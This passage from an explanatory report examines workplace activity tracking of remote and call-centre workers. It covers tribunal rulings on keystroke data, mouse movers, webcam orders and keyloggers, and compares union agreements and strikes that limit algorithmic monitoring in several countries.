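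Meta has promised to make participation optional if MCI returns. That would avoid most of these problems, because employees who did nothing would not be tracked, but managers could still undermine it by pressing their teams to volunteer or rewarding those who did. There are no public figures on how many people used the half-hour pause, and Meta suspended the programme within weeks of introducing it, so this case can't show how employees would have behaved once they were used to the tracking.

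### The protests that don't make the news

These cases can make employers seem to give in more often than they do, because journalists are much more likely to write about a famous company that backs down than about an insurance office where six people complained and nothing happened. Suppose staff object to tracking at 1,000 employers and 50 of them change course. If the press covers 60% of the reversals and 2% of the failures, readers will see 30 successes and 19 failures. Protest will appear to work 61% of the time, when it works 5% of the time.

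Those numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the employers in the well-known cases are clearly unusual. They include a national newspaper, a major bank and two of the world's largest technology companies, all of which care about their public reputation. A little-known debt-collection firm has less to fear from bad publicity.

Publicity helps cause the reversals, as well as affecting which ones people hear about. The Telegraph removed its sensors on the day the story appeared, and Barclays and Microsoft changed course within days of the criticism. Workers who can get a story into the press have a source of strength that most tracked workers lack. This is societal power in the scheme described earlier. Coverage does not always bring a reversal, since an agent in Bogotá can talk to NBC News and still have to sign the contract.

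Some bias runs the other way, because small successes usually go unannounced. A manager may quietly turn off a tracker after a difficult team meeting, or an employer may drop a plan because the staff would hate it. These cases may be more common than the famous ones. Reintroductions are also easy to miss, since a company that brings a tool back under a new name two years later has good reason not to announce it.

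## Dismissals and tribunal cases over activity data

In May 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo fired more than a dozen people in its wealth- and investment-management unit after investigating claims that they had faked work. The bank gave its reasons in filings to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024) quotes the filings as referring to "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work".

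That wording doesn't show how long anyone had been simulating activity, how the bank found out, or whether their real work was late or poor. InvestmentNews points out that it also doesn't show whether they were at home at the time, though The Washington Times (2024) reports that several held hybrid or remote posts in Charlotte, North Carolina.

A broker caught with a mouse mover that costs less than $20 can lose more than a few months' wages, because a brokerage has to tell FINRA why it dismissed a registered employee, and other firms check that record before hiring. The bank had little need to convince a tribunal, since most American employers can dismiss staff without proving misconduct.

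### Is faking activity dishonest?

Wells Fargo said it "does not tolerate unethical behavior". The argument for calling faked activity unethical is that the worker knows her manager takes activity as a sign that she is at her desk, and she uses a device to make him believe she is there when she isn't. A poor measure doesn't excuse this, just as a badly designed timesheet doesn't excuse entering false hours.

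The usual reply is that the score doesn't measure work, as the vendors themselves warn. If the contracts officer from the earlier example nudges the mouse while she reads, the record of mouse movement is false, but her manager correctly believes that she worked the whole hour.

This is a good defence for her, but her record looks the same as that of somebody who was asleep, and a manager who discovers the device has reason to doubt whatever else she tells him. Her better argument is about the penalty, since a warning would seem fairer than dismissal if she finished her work. In that case the deception did her employer little harm, and he helped to cause it by treating a weak measure as the standard she had to meet.

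None of the decisions below involved a worker who faked mouse or keyboard activity, so they don't test that argument. The closest cases are about hours that workers claimed but the logs didn't support.

### False hours

Karlee Besse, an accountant in British Columbia, worked from home for Reach CPA. In February 2022 she began weekly meetings with her manager, which she said she had asked for because she felt unproductive. That month the firm installed a time-tracking program, TimeCamp, on her laptop. In March the firm became concerned that she had logged time to a file she hadn't worked on. It compared about five weeks of her timesheets with TimeCamp's records and found 50.76 hours it couldn't account for, roughly two hours per working day.

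In *Besse v. Reach CPA Inc* (2023), Besse told the Civil Resolution Tribunal that she couldn't get the tracking program TimeCamp to separate work from personal use. The tribunal found that she didn't need to, because TimeCamp automatically recorded which documents and sites she opened and for how long. She also said she had done much of the work on paper and had been afraid to tell the firm. That would be a serious objection to almost any tracker, but TimeCamp had logged her printing too, and the firm said she had printed far too little to support her claim. There was also no sign that she had entered the results of work done on paper into the firm's system.

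She had also said in a recorded meeting, "I've plugged time to files that I didn't touch". She later explained that she had felt cornered and told her employer what he wanted to hear. The tribunal found this hard to accept because she had declined his offer of time to think.

Reach had to prove the misconduct and show that dismissal was proportionate. The tribunal held that Reach had done both, and stressed that trust is essential in remote work, where nobody supervises directly. It rejected Besse's claim for C$5,000 and ordered her to pay the firm C$2,756.89. Just over half of that was pay for the missing hours, and most of the rest was an advance she still owed.

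The best-known case on keystroke data is *Cheikho v Insurance Australia Group* (2023). Suzie Cheikho had worked for the insurer, IAG, for nearly 18 years. HRM Asia's *Employee in Australia fired over WFH inactivity* reports that IAG analysed 49 of her working days between October and December 2022 and concluded that she had started late on 47 and worked less than her rostered hours on 44. The law firm Coleman Greig reports that the records showed more than 117 hours without a keystroke in October.

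Cheikho disputed the data. She said her workload was sometimes slow and that she had used other devices, but she had no evidence to counter the records, according to The New Paper's *Aussie woman sacked for not typing enough while working from home*. She also said IAG had targeted her over her mental health. Insurance News' *Ex-IAG employee loses unfair dismissal case over WFH inactivity* describes a letter in which a doctor said her condition had significantly affected her sleep, memory and functioning. Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, upheld the dismissal, so she received nothing.

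Hunt & Hunt's *FWC confirm Employers right to monitor employees WFH* (2023), a law firm's note, correctly concludes that employers may rely on activity data to dismiss someone for not working. But besides keystroke data, IAG cited missed deadlines and meetings, unfinished tasks and times when nobody could reach the employee. Someone with the same keystroke count who had finished her work would have had a much stronger case.

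Employers can build such a case without tracking software. Employment Law Worldview's *Working from home or hardly working* describes a 2026 decision on Neeraj Kumar, a database manager at Hansen Corporation who kept arriving late to online meetings. His manager checked the company's login and security systems and found negligible activity in periods for which he had claimed full hours. The commission ruled that his dismissal wasn't unfair. HR Grapevine's *'Not logged on'* (2025) reports a British case in which a students' union compared a finance co-ordinator's timesheets with its IT logs and found a discrepancy of at least 53 hours. Her tribunal claim also failed.

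A worker can also ruin an arguable case by deceiving her employer during the dispute. In November 2025, a Melbourne insurance brokerage gave an employee a final warning over her output at home and alleged dishonesty. It later sacked her for editing a document and then filing it in her case against the firm. HRD's *Fair Work backs employer that fired worker over altered document* reports that she called the edit a reflexive correction, but the Fair Work Commission found in September 2026 that the dismissal wasn't unfair.

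### Refusing the camera

In August 2022 the American software company Chetu told an employee in the Netherlands to keep his webcam on throughout a "virtual classroom", part of a corrective programme. He refused to be monitored by camera for nine hours a day, pointing out that the company could already see his screen and track his laptop activity, as the BBC's *Court win for man fired for not keeping webcam on* reports. Chetu replied that being on webcam was no different from being seen in an office, and dismissed him.

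Dutch employers can dismiss people on the spot for an urgent reason, such as stubbornly refusing a reasonable order. The case therefore depended on whether ordering a remote worker to accept camera surveillance was reasonable. The court accepted that repeated refusal might count as defiance, but held that his right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights meant he didn't have to obey, according to the law firm Buren (2023). It awarded him about €75,000, which Fisher Phillips' *US Company's Mandatory Video Surveillance Violated Dutch Remote Worker's Fundamental Right* says included unpaid wages, damages for wrongful termination and unused holiday. The court also released him from a non-competition clause, according to Privacy-Web's *Medewerker onterecht ontslagen voor weigering cameratoezicht*.

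Chetu's absence from court makes the victory less solid, because the judge accepted the employee's account unchallenged. The company told SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, that it had closed its Dutch branch and never received the court papers. A judgment against a company that has left the country may also be hard to collect.

British law gives disabled workers, at least, another way to refuse a camera. Laura Tait sold travel insurance by phone, chat and email from home for Holiday Extras. During a remote training session in August 2023, she asked to turn her camera off because she felt "super anxious". Her employer asked her to start with it on, but she couldn't cope and logged off. In June 2026 an employment tribunal held in *Ms L Tait v Holiday Extras Ltd* that the company should have let her keep her camera off from the day of that session as a reasonable adjustment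 for her disability.

Letting Tait stay off camera was one of nine adjustments that the tribunal said Holiday Extras had failed to make, and probably not the most important, since she mainly wanted more shifts on chat and email. The company hadn't made her appear on camera after that session, and it formally agreed to the adjustment in October 2024. It also used the camera for meetings and training, not to check whether she was at her desk. *Remote worker with anxiety wins discrimination case* (Constantin, 2026) cites lawyers who stress that the ruling doesn't ban camera-on policies. It protects a person with a relevant disability, and her colleagues still have to appear on camera.

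An American lawsuit will test a similar argument against AI monitoring. Glennis Von Sander-Timinski had worked from home for Sutherland Healthcare Solutions since 2018. In August 2026 the company told her that software called Sentinel AI would photograph her through her webcam about every three minutes, or some 160 times a day. She feared that the stress would trigger her lupus, and her doctor asked for less frequent monitoring. Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) reports her claim that the company told her to accept the photographs, make a six-hour round trip to the office every day, or lose her job. It dismissed her on 8 September. No court has ruled on her allegations, but her doctor's request was modest. Photographs every half-hour would have cut the total to 16 a day and still shown whether she was usually there.

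### Data the employer shouldn't have collected

A German web developer kept his job despite admitting to private work at the office. Buse's *The Federal Labour Court on data collected by keyloggers* says his employer emailed staff that it would log and permanently store internet traffic, and gave them a week to object. It then installed a keylogger, which recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots. When the company confronted him, he admitted programming a computer game and writing emails for his father's firm, but said he had done little of it and mostly during breaks. Orrick's *Germany* says the keylogger data pointed to considerable private activity during working time.

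In July 2017, the Federal Labour Court ruled that the employer could not use the keylogger data. Recording everything a person types, without a concrete suspicion of a crime or serious breach of duty, violated the employee's right to control information about himself. That left only what he had admitted, which didn't justify dismissal without an earlier warning. Schreiner (2018), in *Evidence from long-term keylogger surveillance cannot be used in a dismissal lawsuit*, concludes that employers who watch staff constantly will be in a weak position if they dismiss someone over what they find.

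Six weeks later the European Court of Human Rights decided *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned private use of its equipment. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week. When it questioned him, he wrote that he had used the account only for work. The company then produced 45 pages of transcripts, including intimate messages to his fiancée and his brother, and fired him. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

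The European court ruled by 11 votes to 6 that those courts had failed to protect his private life. They should have asked whether the company had warned him beforehand about the nature and extent of the monitoring, how intrusive it was and what justified it. They should also have considered whether a milder method would have worked, what the company did with the results, and what safeguards he had. He knew that private use was banned, but not necessarily that somebody might read his messages. Ten years after losing his job, he received €1,365 for legal costs and no damages.

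### Disputing what the data mean

The owner of a small British accountancy firm secretly installed spyware on the computer of her only full-time employee, Miss Lanuszka. The spyware recorded 2 hours 33 minutes of use over two days in July 2023. The firm classed 1 hour 24 minutes of this as personal and dismissed her that month. She worked in an office, but the argument over what counts as personal use would be the same for someone working at home.

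In *Miss A Lanuszka v Accountancy MK Services Limited* (2025), the employment tribunal found that much of the "personal" time was work, including use of a planning website, Excel training and practice with presentations. Lanuszka had also looked at property listings and shopping sites, but nobody had forbidden personal use, and the owner did the same. The firm never asked her for an explanation.

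The owner produced a diary of earlier warnings, but the tribunal concluded that she had written it after an adjourned hearing in 2024. One entry had her sister witnessing a conversation at a time when, by the sister's own evidence, she was out of the country. The tribunal decided that the owner had gathered the computer data as a pretext, because she wanted to dismiss Lanuszka before Lanuszka qualified to claim unfair dismissal. It awarded Lanuszka £14,120.41, including a 20% increase to part of the award because the firm had followed no fair procedure. Sian, the BT agent, also described data being used as a pretext.

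Employers' technical evidence can also be too weak. An Australian employer accused a worker of remotely deleting company data but declined her offer to have her laptop examined. The Fair Work Commission awarded her compensation, HRD's *Unauthorised remote access?* reports. Although she was accused of sabotage rather than idleness, her offer contrasts with the case of Cheikho, who took no comparable step to prove that she had used other devices.

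### What decided the cases

| Case | Question for the court | Result for the worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Besse, Canada | Did she commit misconduct serious enough to end the relationship? | Lost, and had to pay C$2,756.89 |
| Cheikho and Kumar, Australia | Was the dismissal unfair? | Both lost |
| Chetu, Netherlands | Was the camera order reasonable? | Won about €75,000 |
| Keylogger, Germany | Could the employer use the data? | Dismissal invalid |
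| Bărbulescu, Romania | Did the national courts protect his private life? | Won €1,365 in costs |
| Lanuszka, UK | Did the employer have a fair reason and act reasonably? | Won £14,120.41 |
| Tait, UK | Did the employer fail to adjust for her disability? | Won on nine adjustments |

Deception hurt workers' cases the most. Besse, Kumar and the students' union employee had all claimed hours on timesheets that the logs contradicted, so the argument was about a plain false statement rather than whether a score measures work. Using a mouse mover is similarly deceptive, and a worker caught doing so would probably have done badly before the same tribunals unless she could show finished work. Bărbulescu, however, won even though he had denied in writing that he sent private messages.

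In the Dutch, German and Strasbourg cases, whether the employer had announced its monitoring mattered less than whether the judges thought such close monitoring was justified. The German employer had announced its monitoring but still lost because its keylogger was far too intrusive. The Canadian and Australian decisions mostly concerned whether the worker had done what the employer alleged. A German court might have excluded keystroke records like Cheikho's, unless IAG already had concrete grounds to suspect her.

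In a misconduct case, a British tribunal asks whether the employer genuinely believed in the misconduct, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. It doesn't decide for itself whether the worker did it. An employer could therefore rely on a misleading activity score and still win if he had investigated properly, so it is important for the contracts officer to produce her marked-up contracts at the disciplinary meeting, before her employer decides. The same test helps a worker whose employer investigates carelessly. HR Magazine's *Employee wins tribunal despite not doing work* describes a security manager, Nicholas Kitaruth, whose dismissal was unfair even though the tribunal found that he had completed no work on the days in dispute.

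Most of the workers who won got money for a lost job, but their employers could still track everyone else. The German ruling went further because it makes blanket keylogging nearly useless as evidence against other employees. It comes closest to the fourth grade of success, an enforceable rule.

### Disputes that end without a judgment

Such disputes usually end in a settlement. According to the judgment in Tait's case, Holiday Extras offered her one in April 2024 and said the alternative was a procedure to assess whether she was capable of doing the job. She declined, but if she had accepted, there would have been no public ruling on the camera.

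Both sides often have good reason to settle. Suppose a dismissed worker could win £14,000, and a hearing would cost her and her employer £5,000 each in legal fees that they can't recover. If both put her chance of winning at 60%, she can expect to gain £3,400 from a hearing after fees and the employer can expect to lose £13,400, so any settlement between those amounts leaves both better off. On money alone, they would go to a hearing only if her estimate of her chances exceeded the employer's by more than 71 percentage points, because a smaller disagreement would be worth less than their combined £10,000 in fees. Some people also fight on principle or for publicity. The cases that reach judgment are therefore unusual, and the share that workers win is a poor guide to how tracked workers fare in general.

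Many others never start a claim. Lanuszka could sue only because the tribunal counted her years at the owner's previous company. Counting from the start date in her contract, she had 23 months' service, one month short of the two years she needed. A freelancer usually has no dismissal to challenge, and a worker who finds another job within a month may have too little to gain. Union members can often take the dispute to arbitration under their contract instead, which also keeps it out of the court records.

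## Studies of union bargaining and strikes

Tribunals examine activity data after an employer has fired someone, but a union contract can restrict how the employer uses the data while the worker still has the job, and it protects her colleagues too. If the employer breaks the contract, the union can file a grievance, a formal complaint that the two sides first try to settle themselves. In North America, an unsettled grievance usually goes to an arbitrator, a neutral outsider whose decision binds both sides. A clause that limits tracking is therefore an enforceable rule, the highest of the four grades of success, but the union can enforce it only while the contract lasts and if someone notices a breach.

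Unions have begun to collect such clauses and copy them from one another. In April 2023, Public Services International, a federation of public-sector unions, opened an online database of about 140 clauses on digital technology, which later grew to more than 500, according to OECD Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining agreements*. A database from UNI Europa, a federation of service unions, holds 23 agreements on AI and algorithmic management. These are counts of clauses and agreements, so they don't show how many call-centre agents have such protection.

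### What the clauses say

The Communications Workers of America (CWA) has negotiated agreements at major US telecoms companies and airlines that restrict discipline over missed time targets, such as average handle time or schedule adherence. Managers can still measure agents' speed, but they must use the figures mainly for training. Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) describe these and many other agreements in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards.

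Contract clauses that forbid dismissal over a low score also remove one motive for cheating, because workers no longer need to fake a good score to keep their jobs. They may still cheat to get free time.

Small differences in an agreement's wording affect how well it protects workers. At the American delivery company UPS, tracking data from vehicles can't be the sole basis for discipline, so a manager needs only one more piece of evidence. Parcelforce, a British parcel company, agreed not to use new driver-tracking technology for discipline, even as a source of information. Other promises are too vague to enforce. In 2023 the game developer ZeniMax, a Microsoft subsidiary, committed itself to "uses of AI that augment human ingenuity and capacities", and an arbitrator would struggle to say what breaks that promise. The same agreement requires ZeniMax to tell the union when AI may affect its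 members' work and to bargain over the effects on request. That part is much stronger, because a union can easily prove that it never received a notice.

Portside reports that CWA has won a requirement at some call centres that managers tell agents whenever they record calls. One union agreement forbids managers to track calls with keyword searches. In Spain, a 2021 agreement for the banking sector gives employees the right not to face decisions based only on automated variables, and to ask for a human to step in. UNI Global Union's *Algorithmic Management*, a guide for unions, adds that the reviewer must have the authority to change the outcome. Otherwise a busy supervisor can meet the requirement by approving whatever the software recommends.

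Getting an employer to explain how its software assesses workers can take years. In 2019, IBM Japan introduced AI software that assessed employees on 40 items to inform pay decisions. IBM refused to tell its union which factors the software used, and the union filed a complaint with the Tokyo labour relations commission in 2020. Under a 2024 settlement, IBM must disclose how it uses AI in pay reviews and negotiate with the union if questions arise about the method.

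Each kind of clause leaves management some discretion. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of what the clauses permit, not a list of documented abuses.

| Clause | What it prevents | What management can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No discipline over time targets | Dismissal for slow calls | Press slow agents in coaching sessions |
| Team-level reporting only | Rankings of named agents | Press the whole team |
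| Advance notice | Secret tracking | Track openly |
| No keyword searches | Trawling through old calls for mistakes | Listen to calls one at a time |
| Human review | Penalties that software imposes alone | Approve the software's recommendation |
| Disclosure to the union | Hidden criteria | Keep criteria that the union dislikes |

### When every call leaves a transcript

*Contested Automation* (2026), by Sean O'Brady of McMaster University, examines how unions contest the harm that algorithms and AI do to call-centre jobs. It combines labour process theory with the power resources approach. The "double indeterminacy" in its subtitle comes from labour process theory and means that an employer can't be sure how hard an agent will work or how long she will stay. Tracking may make agents work harder, but O'Brady told Isaacs (2026), in *Angry callers, complex calls*, that the stress and burnout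 also push people to leave, which costs the employer money.

In the same interview he said that chatbots now handle the simple questions, so agents mostly get complicated calls from customers already annoyed by the chatbot. This makes an old handle-time target harder to meet, even for agents who work just as they did before. A clause against discipline over handle time protects agents from this change even if the target stays the same.

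Automated transcripts can weaken the just-cause protection in most US and Canadian union contracts, which normally requires an employer to show an arbitrator a good reason for a dismissal. Managers used to bring up a bad call, O'Brady said, and the union would reply that the agent had poor training or a bad week, and that her statistics for the past year were good. Now a manager who wants to get rid of an agent, perhaps because she complained or took a lot of leave, can go through transcripts made by a language model and list every mistake. Even top performers make mistakes, so a manager can build such a file on anyone, and arbitrators who review it often don't see that the agent was singled out.

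Suppose an agent takes 2,000 calls a month and makes a mistake in one of every 200, or 120 a year. A team leader who listens to three random calls a month would hear one of these mistakes about every five and a half years, while a search of the transcripts could find nearly all 120. Even if her colleagues make mistakes twice as often, a file of 120 documented errors looks damning to an arbitrator who sees no one else's.

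The union therefore needs the colleagues' error rates as well as her transcripts. It could also bargain for a rule that managers may use only randomly chosen calls as evidence. The ban on keyword searches works similarly, because it slows down a manager who is looking for one person's mistakes. Sian, the BT agent, had described managers using other data to look for mistakes in this way.

O'Brady reports that unions still protect many of these workers, but that some unions are finding this harder. He gives no count of arbitrations won and lost, so it isn't clear how far just-cause protection has weakened. Agents without a union usually don't have this protection.

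### Keeping quiet to stay at home

A contract also depends on workers being willing to complain. In *Spatial Control, Precarity, and Union Resistance in Digital Remote Work*, Doellgast, O'Brady and Kim (2026) used interviews, focus groups and a worker survey to study the move to home working in US and Canadian call centres. They use the term "spatial control" to describe how an employer who decides where agents work can use that decision to win concessions on other matters, because agents like working from home.

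They connect this control with three kinds of insecurity. Agents may feel less secure in their jobs. Their income may suffer when the employer passes on the costs and risks of a home office, for instance by limiting refunds for equipment or making agents bear the cost of an internet outage. They may also lose contact with one another and with their union, which makes it harder to have a say.

O'Brady told Isaacs that grievances have fallen because agents worry about losing access to home working. An invented example shows how a small risk of that loss could deter an agent from complaining, even if her manager has never threatened her or punished anyone. An internet outage costs her two hours' pay, or $40, and she has a 70% chance of winning it back through a grievance, so the grievance is worth $28 to her. Working from home saves her $300 a month in travel and childcare. If she thinks there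 is even a 1% chance that complaining will bring her back to the office for a year, her expected loss is $36, and she keeps quiet.

The German agents on short contracts kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs. The agents whose grievances fell may be in little danger of dismissal but still fear losing something, probably the option to work from home. That fear is also consistent with ExpressVPN's American survey, in which many people preferred monitoring at home to a full-time return to the office. But fear may not explain the whole fall in grievances. An agent at home no longer runs into her union representative, so she may not learn that she has a grievance to file. Some complaints about the office, such as noise, presumably disappear too.

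A union can reduce the risk by filing grievances in its own name where the contract allows it. If 50 agents each lost $40, the union could file one grievance for $2,000 without identifying any of them as the person who complained. Unions can also bargain over home working itself, and some have won provisions that stop managers from arbitrarily refusing requests to work from home. These provisions may do more to protect agents who complain about tracking than another limit on the tracker would, because an agent with a secure right to work at home can complain about her webcam without risking that right.

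Canadian workers have no general right to work from home, and O'Brady said that even unionised workers struggle to negotiate better rights. They are also reluctant to strike over the issue. Doellgast, O'Brady and Kim found that local unions resisted spatial control with uneven success, and concluded that unions must both defend home working and limit its harms. This is difficult in practice because an employer can offer one in exchange for the other.

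### Two telecoms companies, two kinds of law

European unions can rely on stronger law. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2023) compares contact centres at two similar telecoms companies, one German and one Norwegian. Worker representatives at both companies protected agents' privacy and some of their freedom to decide how to work, but used different legal powers.

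In Germany, the works council used its co-determination rights over monitoring technology to negotiate general rules in advance. Management must consult the council before buying new technology and set out its two-year plans for digital systems (Greco, 2023, *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers*). Consultation is much more useful before a purchase than after it, because an employer who has already paid for a system has a strong reason to defend it.

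The ILO paper describes the rules at Deutsche Telekom. Management may see performance figures only for groups of at least five employees. Agents can see their own figures and choose whether to share them with their team leader, but team leaders aren't allowed to ask for them. The agreements prohibit speech analytics that monitors emotions and regulate when, and for how long, team leaders may listen to calls. Managers can see only the calendar information a project needs. Employees don't have to turn on their cameras in meetings, and the company can't use the video-meeting software to measure their working time. A committee with equal numbers from management and the works council reviews how the company uses employee data.

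A five-person minimum for group data can fail to hide an individual's results if managers choose the groups freely. Suppose six agents handle the same number of calls, and their average handle time is 400 seconds. If a manager then asks for the average of everyone except Anna and gets 380, Anna's average must be 500 seconds (6 × 400 − 5 × 380). Deutsche Telekom's agreement on workforce analytics guards against this by requiring that nobody be able to draw conclusions about an individual from the data.

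Voluntary sharing has a weakness too. An agent with excellent figures has good reason to show them to her team leader, and if several agents do, he will start to suspect the ones who don't. The ban on asking slows this down but can't prevent it. The arrangement still lets an agent use her own record to defend herself, a benefit the Polish operators valued.

O'Brady said that managers often agree to team-level monitoring because it encourages professionalism and reduces the costs of unhealthy work. But a manager who sees only the team's average can't tell which agent needs help. In Italy, unions at the telecoms companies Wind and TIM won a related limit in 2022, under which the companies may use AI to match callers with agents (predictive routing) but not to monitor individuals. Predictive routing has to estimate each agent's performance to work, so the agreement limits how managers use those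 estimates but doesn't stop the software from producing them.

At the Norwegian company, management introduced AI-enabled software with new forms of surveillance, and video monitoring that could record agents' computer screens. When the union couldn't reach an agreement with management, it complained to the national data protection authority, which ruled that the monitoring system broke the law. Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University told Greco that the ruling "gave the union leverage to bring management back to the negotiating table". A joint taskforce later restricted the use of an AI speech-analytics tool for identifying individuals' performance, and management consulted the unions on a training platform used to look for gaps in agents' skills.

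| | German company | Norwegian company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main legal power | Co-determination, so management needs the works council's agreement | Data-protection law, which a public authority enforces |
| How the representatives used it | To set rules before new systems arrived | To stop monitoring after talks had failed |
| What they protected | Consultation before purchases and limits on monitoring | Agents' screens and, later, individual data from speech analytics |
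| Who can use that power | Workers with an effective works council | All workers |

Co-determination seems to work better for those who have it, because the works council can shape a system before anyone has to work under it. Doellgast considers the Norwegian approach less efficient but notes that Norway's law covers everyone, while many Germans have a weak council or no collective agreement. Most of the German agents Bronowicka and colleagues interviewed had never connected their council with monitoring.

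Other German evidence suggests that results vary widely. The ILO paper cites a 2023 survey of 385 managers and 224 works councillors in which about half described cooperation over AI and the rest described conflict. *Algorithmic Management*, a German study, cites research showing that low union membership and limited bargaining can leave works councils powerless over such systems. At one logistics company, the council got an agreement that stopped management from using new software to raise targets or cut jobs, but it had no continuing part in how the software ran because only management understood the system.

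The works councillors at Deutsche Telekom felt that their agreements had improved health and safety and increased staff trust in new tools. They negotiated those agreements, so they aren't neutral judges, and a survey of agents before and after would be better evidence. The agreements also helped managers, because settled rules made the council less likely to oppose an expensive system.

### Telephone workers and the Bell companies

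American unions have limited surveillance without co-determination, though they needed other sources of strength. *Resistance in the Digital Workplace* covers call centres at AT&T and Bell Atlantic, two companies from the old Bell telephone system, between 1965 and 2005. Its author, Debbie Goldman, had worked in CWA's research department, which gave her unusual access to the people involved and probably some sympathy for the union's side.

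In the 1970s and early 1980s, Victoria Kintzer, a service representative at Bell of Pennsylvania, looked up customers in a file cabinet beside her desk and sometimes stopped to chat when she fetched a record from a colleague's. Even then, a supervisor listened to some of her calls, and she had to raise her hand to go to the toilet. By 1994, calls came through her headset without a pause. Software logged the length of each call, the time between calls, her adherence to the schedule, her sales and the keystrokes she used for a task. Supervisors disciplined people who missed their targets.

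The representatives fought these changes for decades. In 1979 the union held a "Job Pressures Day", and it later circulated flyers against adherence monitoring. In 2000 the representatives took part in a successful strike against Verizon (formerly Bell Atlantic), whose goals included a package of stress-relief measures. They also fought outsourcing, losing at AT&T and winning at Bell Atlantic.

Unlike workers in almost all other American call centres, the representatives had a union, CWA, which had bargained with the Bell companies since shortly after the Second World War. But male technicians dominated the union, and the mostly female representatives had to win influence inside it before it would fight for them. As automation reduced the number of operators and competition made sales more important, the representatives mattered more to both the union and the company.

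American law also weakened their position. Employers have traditionally treated technology and the organisation of work as management decisions that they don't have to negotiate. A union therefore has to win influence over tracking by making the rest of the contract harder to settle, mainly by striking. A German works council can get a similar limit on tracking by refusing to sign an agreement.

### Strikes at a Portuguese contact centre

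Agents can also strike without a collective agreement or secure jobs. In *Contact centre workers*, Alves studied a centre serving a Portuguese energy company that he calls Energy. Most of its agents worked for a temporary agency and earned far less than Energy's own staff. Supervisors constantly pressed them to shorten their calls, and one agent said any mistake led to a pay deduction.

The workers first acted collectively in 2010, when the agency went bankrupt. They contacted a union that represented Energy's employees, went on strike and demonstrated. They kept their jobs and existing rights, though they had to sign with a new agency. Alves considers this success crucial to what followed because it convinced the workers that acting together could work.

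In 2015 the agents asked for a monthly raise of €30, better working conditions and direct employment by Energy. They also wanted the company to move money from bonuses into basic pay, and one leaflet read, "We want more for wages and less for bonuses!" That demand matters for tracking because agents are under less pressure from a performance score when less of their pay depends on it. After strikes in December and January, the agency offered €9 more to one pay grade and €1 more to another, along with a bonus of 20% to 30% of the wage, even though the agents had asked for less variable pay. The agents refused, and the agency broke off negotiations and then imposed the €9 and €1 raises.

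The agents struck again in June and July 2016 and in each of the next three years. Energy finally agreed to meet the union in November 2017, but in 2019 the agency was still refusing to negotiate, and agents were also fighting a plan to move some of the work to a town in the south. After 2016 their pay rose only through increases in the national minimum wage, which went from €530 a month in 2016 to €635 in 2020.

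An agent in the grade that received a raise of €1 a month earned about €654 a month, so she lost roughly €30 in pay for each day on strike. At €1 a month, she would need about two and a half years to earn back one day's lost pay, compared with one month if she had won the full €30. This helps to explain why participation rose and fell, and one agent named low wages as an obstacle to more strike days. The strikes may still have prevented something worse, but there's no way to tell from one centre.

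The agents gave one union delegate much of the credit for mobilising people. They could phone her whenever they needed help, and one agent described her as a trade unionist, psychologist and social worker. Alves concludes that face-to-face contact remains essential. His evidence comes from six agents recruited by snowball sampling, two delegates and a union official, who might be expected to value the union's work. All six agents could meet the delegate at work, which people who work from home usually can't do.

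Rural health workers in the Indian state of Haryana protested directly against tracking, whereas the Portuguese strikes were mainly about pay and contracts. The government had given the health workers smartphones for their work, then required them to install an app that could monitor their phone use and add or delete programs. According to the ILO paper, 15,000 workers joined protests in several places and demanded that the government either drop the app or take the phones back. Officials no longer force them to install it. The offer to return the phones probably helped, because the government relied on the workers to use them to record their activities.

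### When the employer can take the work elsewhere

Strikes and contract clauses depend on the employer needing these particular workers. In their ILO paper, Doellgast and colleagues argue that bargaining over AI works best when employers can't easily replace or outsource staff, when workers have collective rights, and when unions include people in weaker positions. Call-centre employers can often outsource easily, because software can send a call to another city or country in seconds.

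Outsourcing also makes it hard to bargain with the company that sets the targets. Kookmin Bank (KB), the Korean bank that backed down over 240 call-centre layoffs, used about 1,000 agents employed by five contractors. The agents' union had set up a protest tent outside the bank, and the union for the bank's own staff had condemned the layoffs. But KB wasn't the agents' employer and could try to cut the jobs again when the contracts next came up for renewal. The union has since campaigned for rules that would make financial companies employ their agents directly.

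A 2010 agreement requires Deutsche Telekom to cut back on subcontractors first when automation reduces the amount of work, and to retrain its own employees for other jobs. This gives employees enough security to discuss new technology calmly, but the subcontractors' agents, who already have weaker rights, lose their work first.

People on short contracts may agree to tracking they oppose. HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, a Korean shipbuilder, installed facial recognition to check some 18,000 subcontracted workers in and out. The subcontractors reported that 93% of the workers had signed consent forms. The union said managers had warned workers that refusing could put their contract renewals at risk. More than 4,000 of the workers later signed a petition against the system. An employer's consent figures are a poor guide to what workers want, and call-centre agents on temporary contracts face the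 same pressure.

Some agents don't see AI monitoring as a grievance. In the Dominican Republic, outsourced call centres monitor agents constantly and use the figures to justify dismissals or withhold severance pay. But when a union there held focus groups on AI, workers generally said AI helped them do their jobs, which has made it difficult to organise around surveillance. The workers may be right about the tools they have used so far. Employers are only beginning to add speech and sentiment analysis, and the union is trying to explain the risks before those systems become routine.

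In India, a union for IT and outsourcing workers published a charter in 2021 that demanded information about the data employers collect and a limit on tracking, but employers don't have to accept it. Teleperformance, a large outsourcing company, has a global agreement that does commit it to respect the right to organise, though agents still need enough union members in each centre to bargain.

### Catching the employer breaking the rules

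An agent can rarely see which tracking data her manager looks at. If a contract bans discipline over handle time, he can still decide from her handle time that she is too slow, then discipline her for a mistake in a transcript instead. She would suspect the real reason but have trouble proving it. Portside quotes Doellgast as saying that American workers without a union aren't entitled to any information about these tools and notice only the tools' effects on them.

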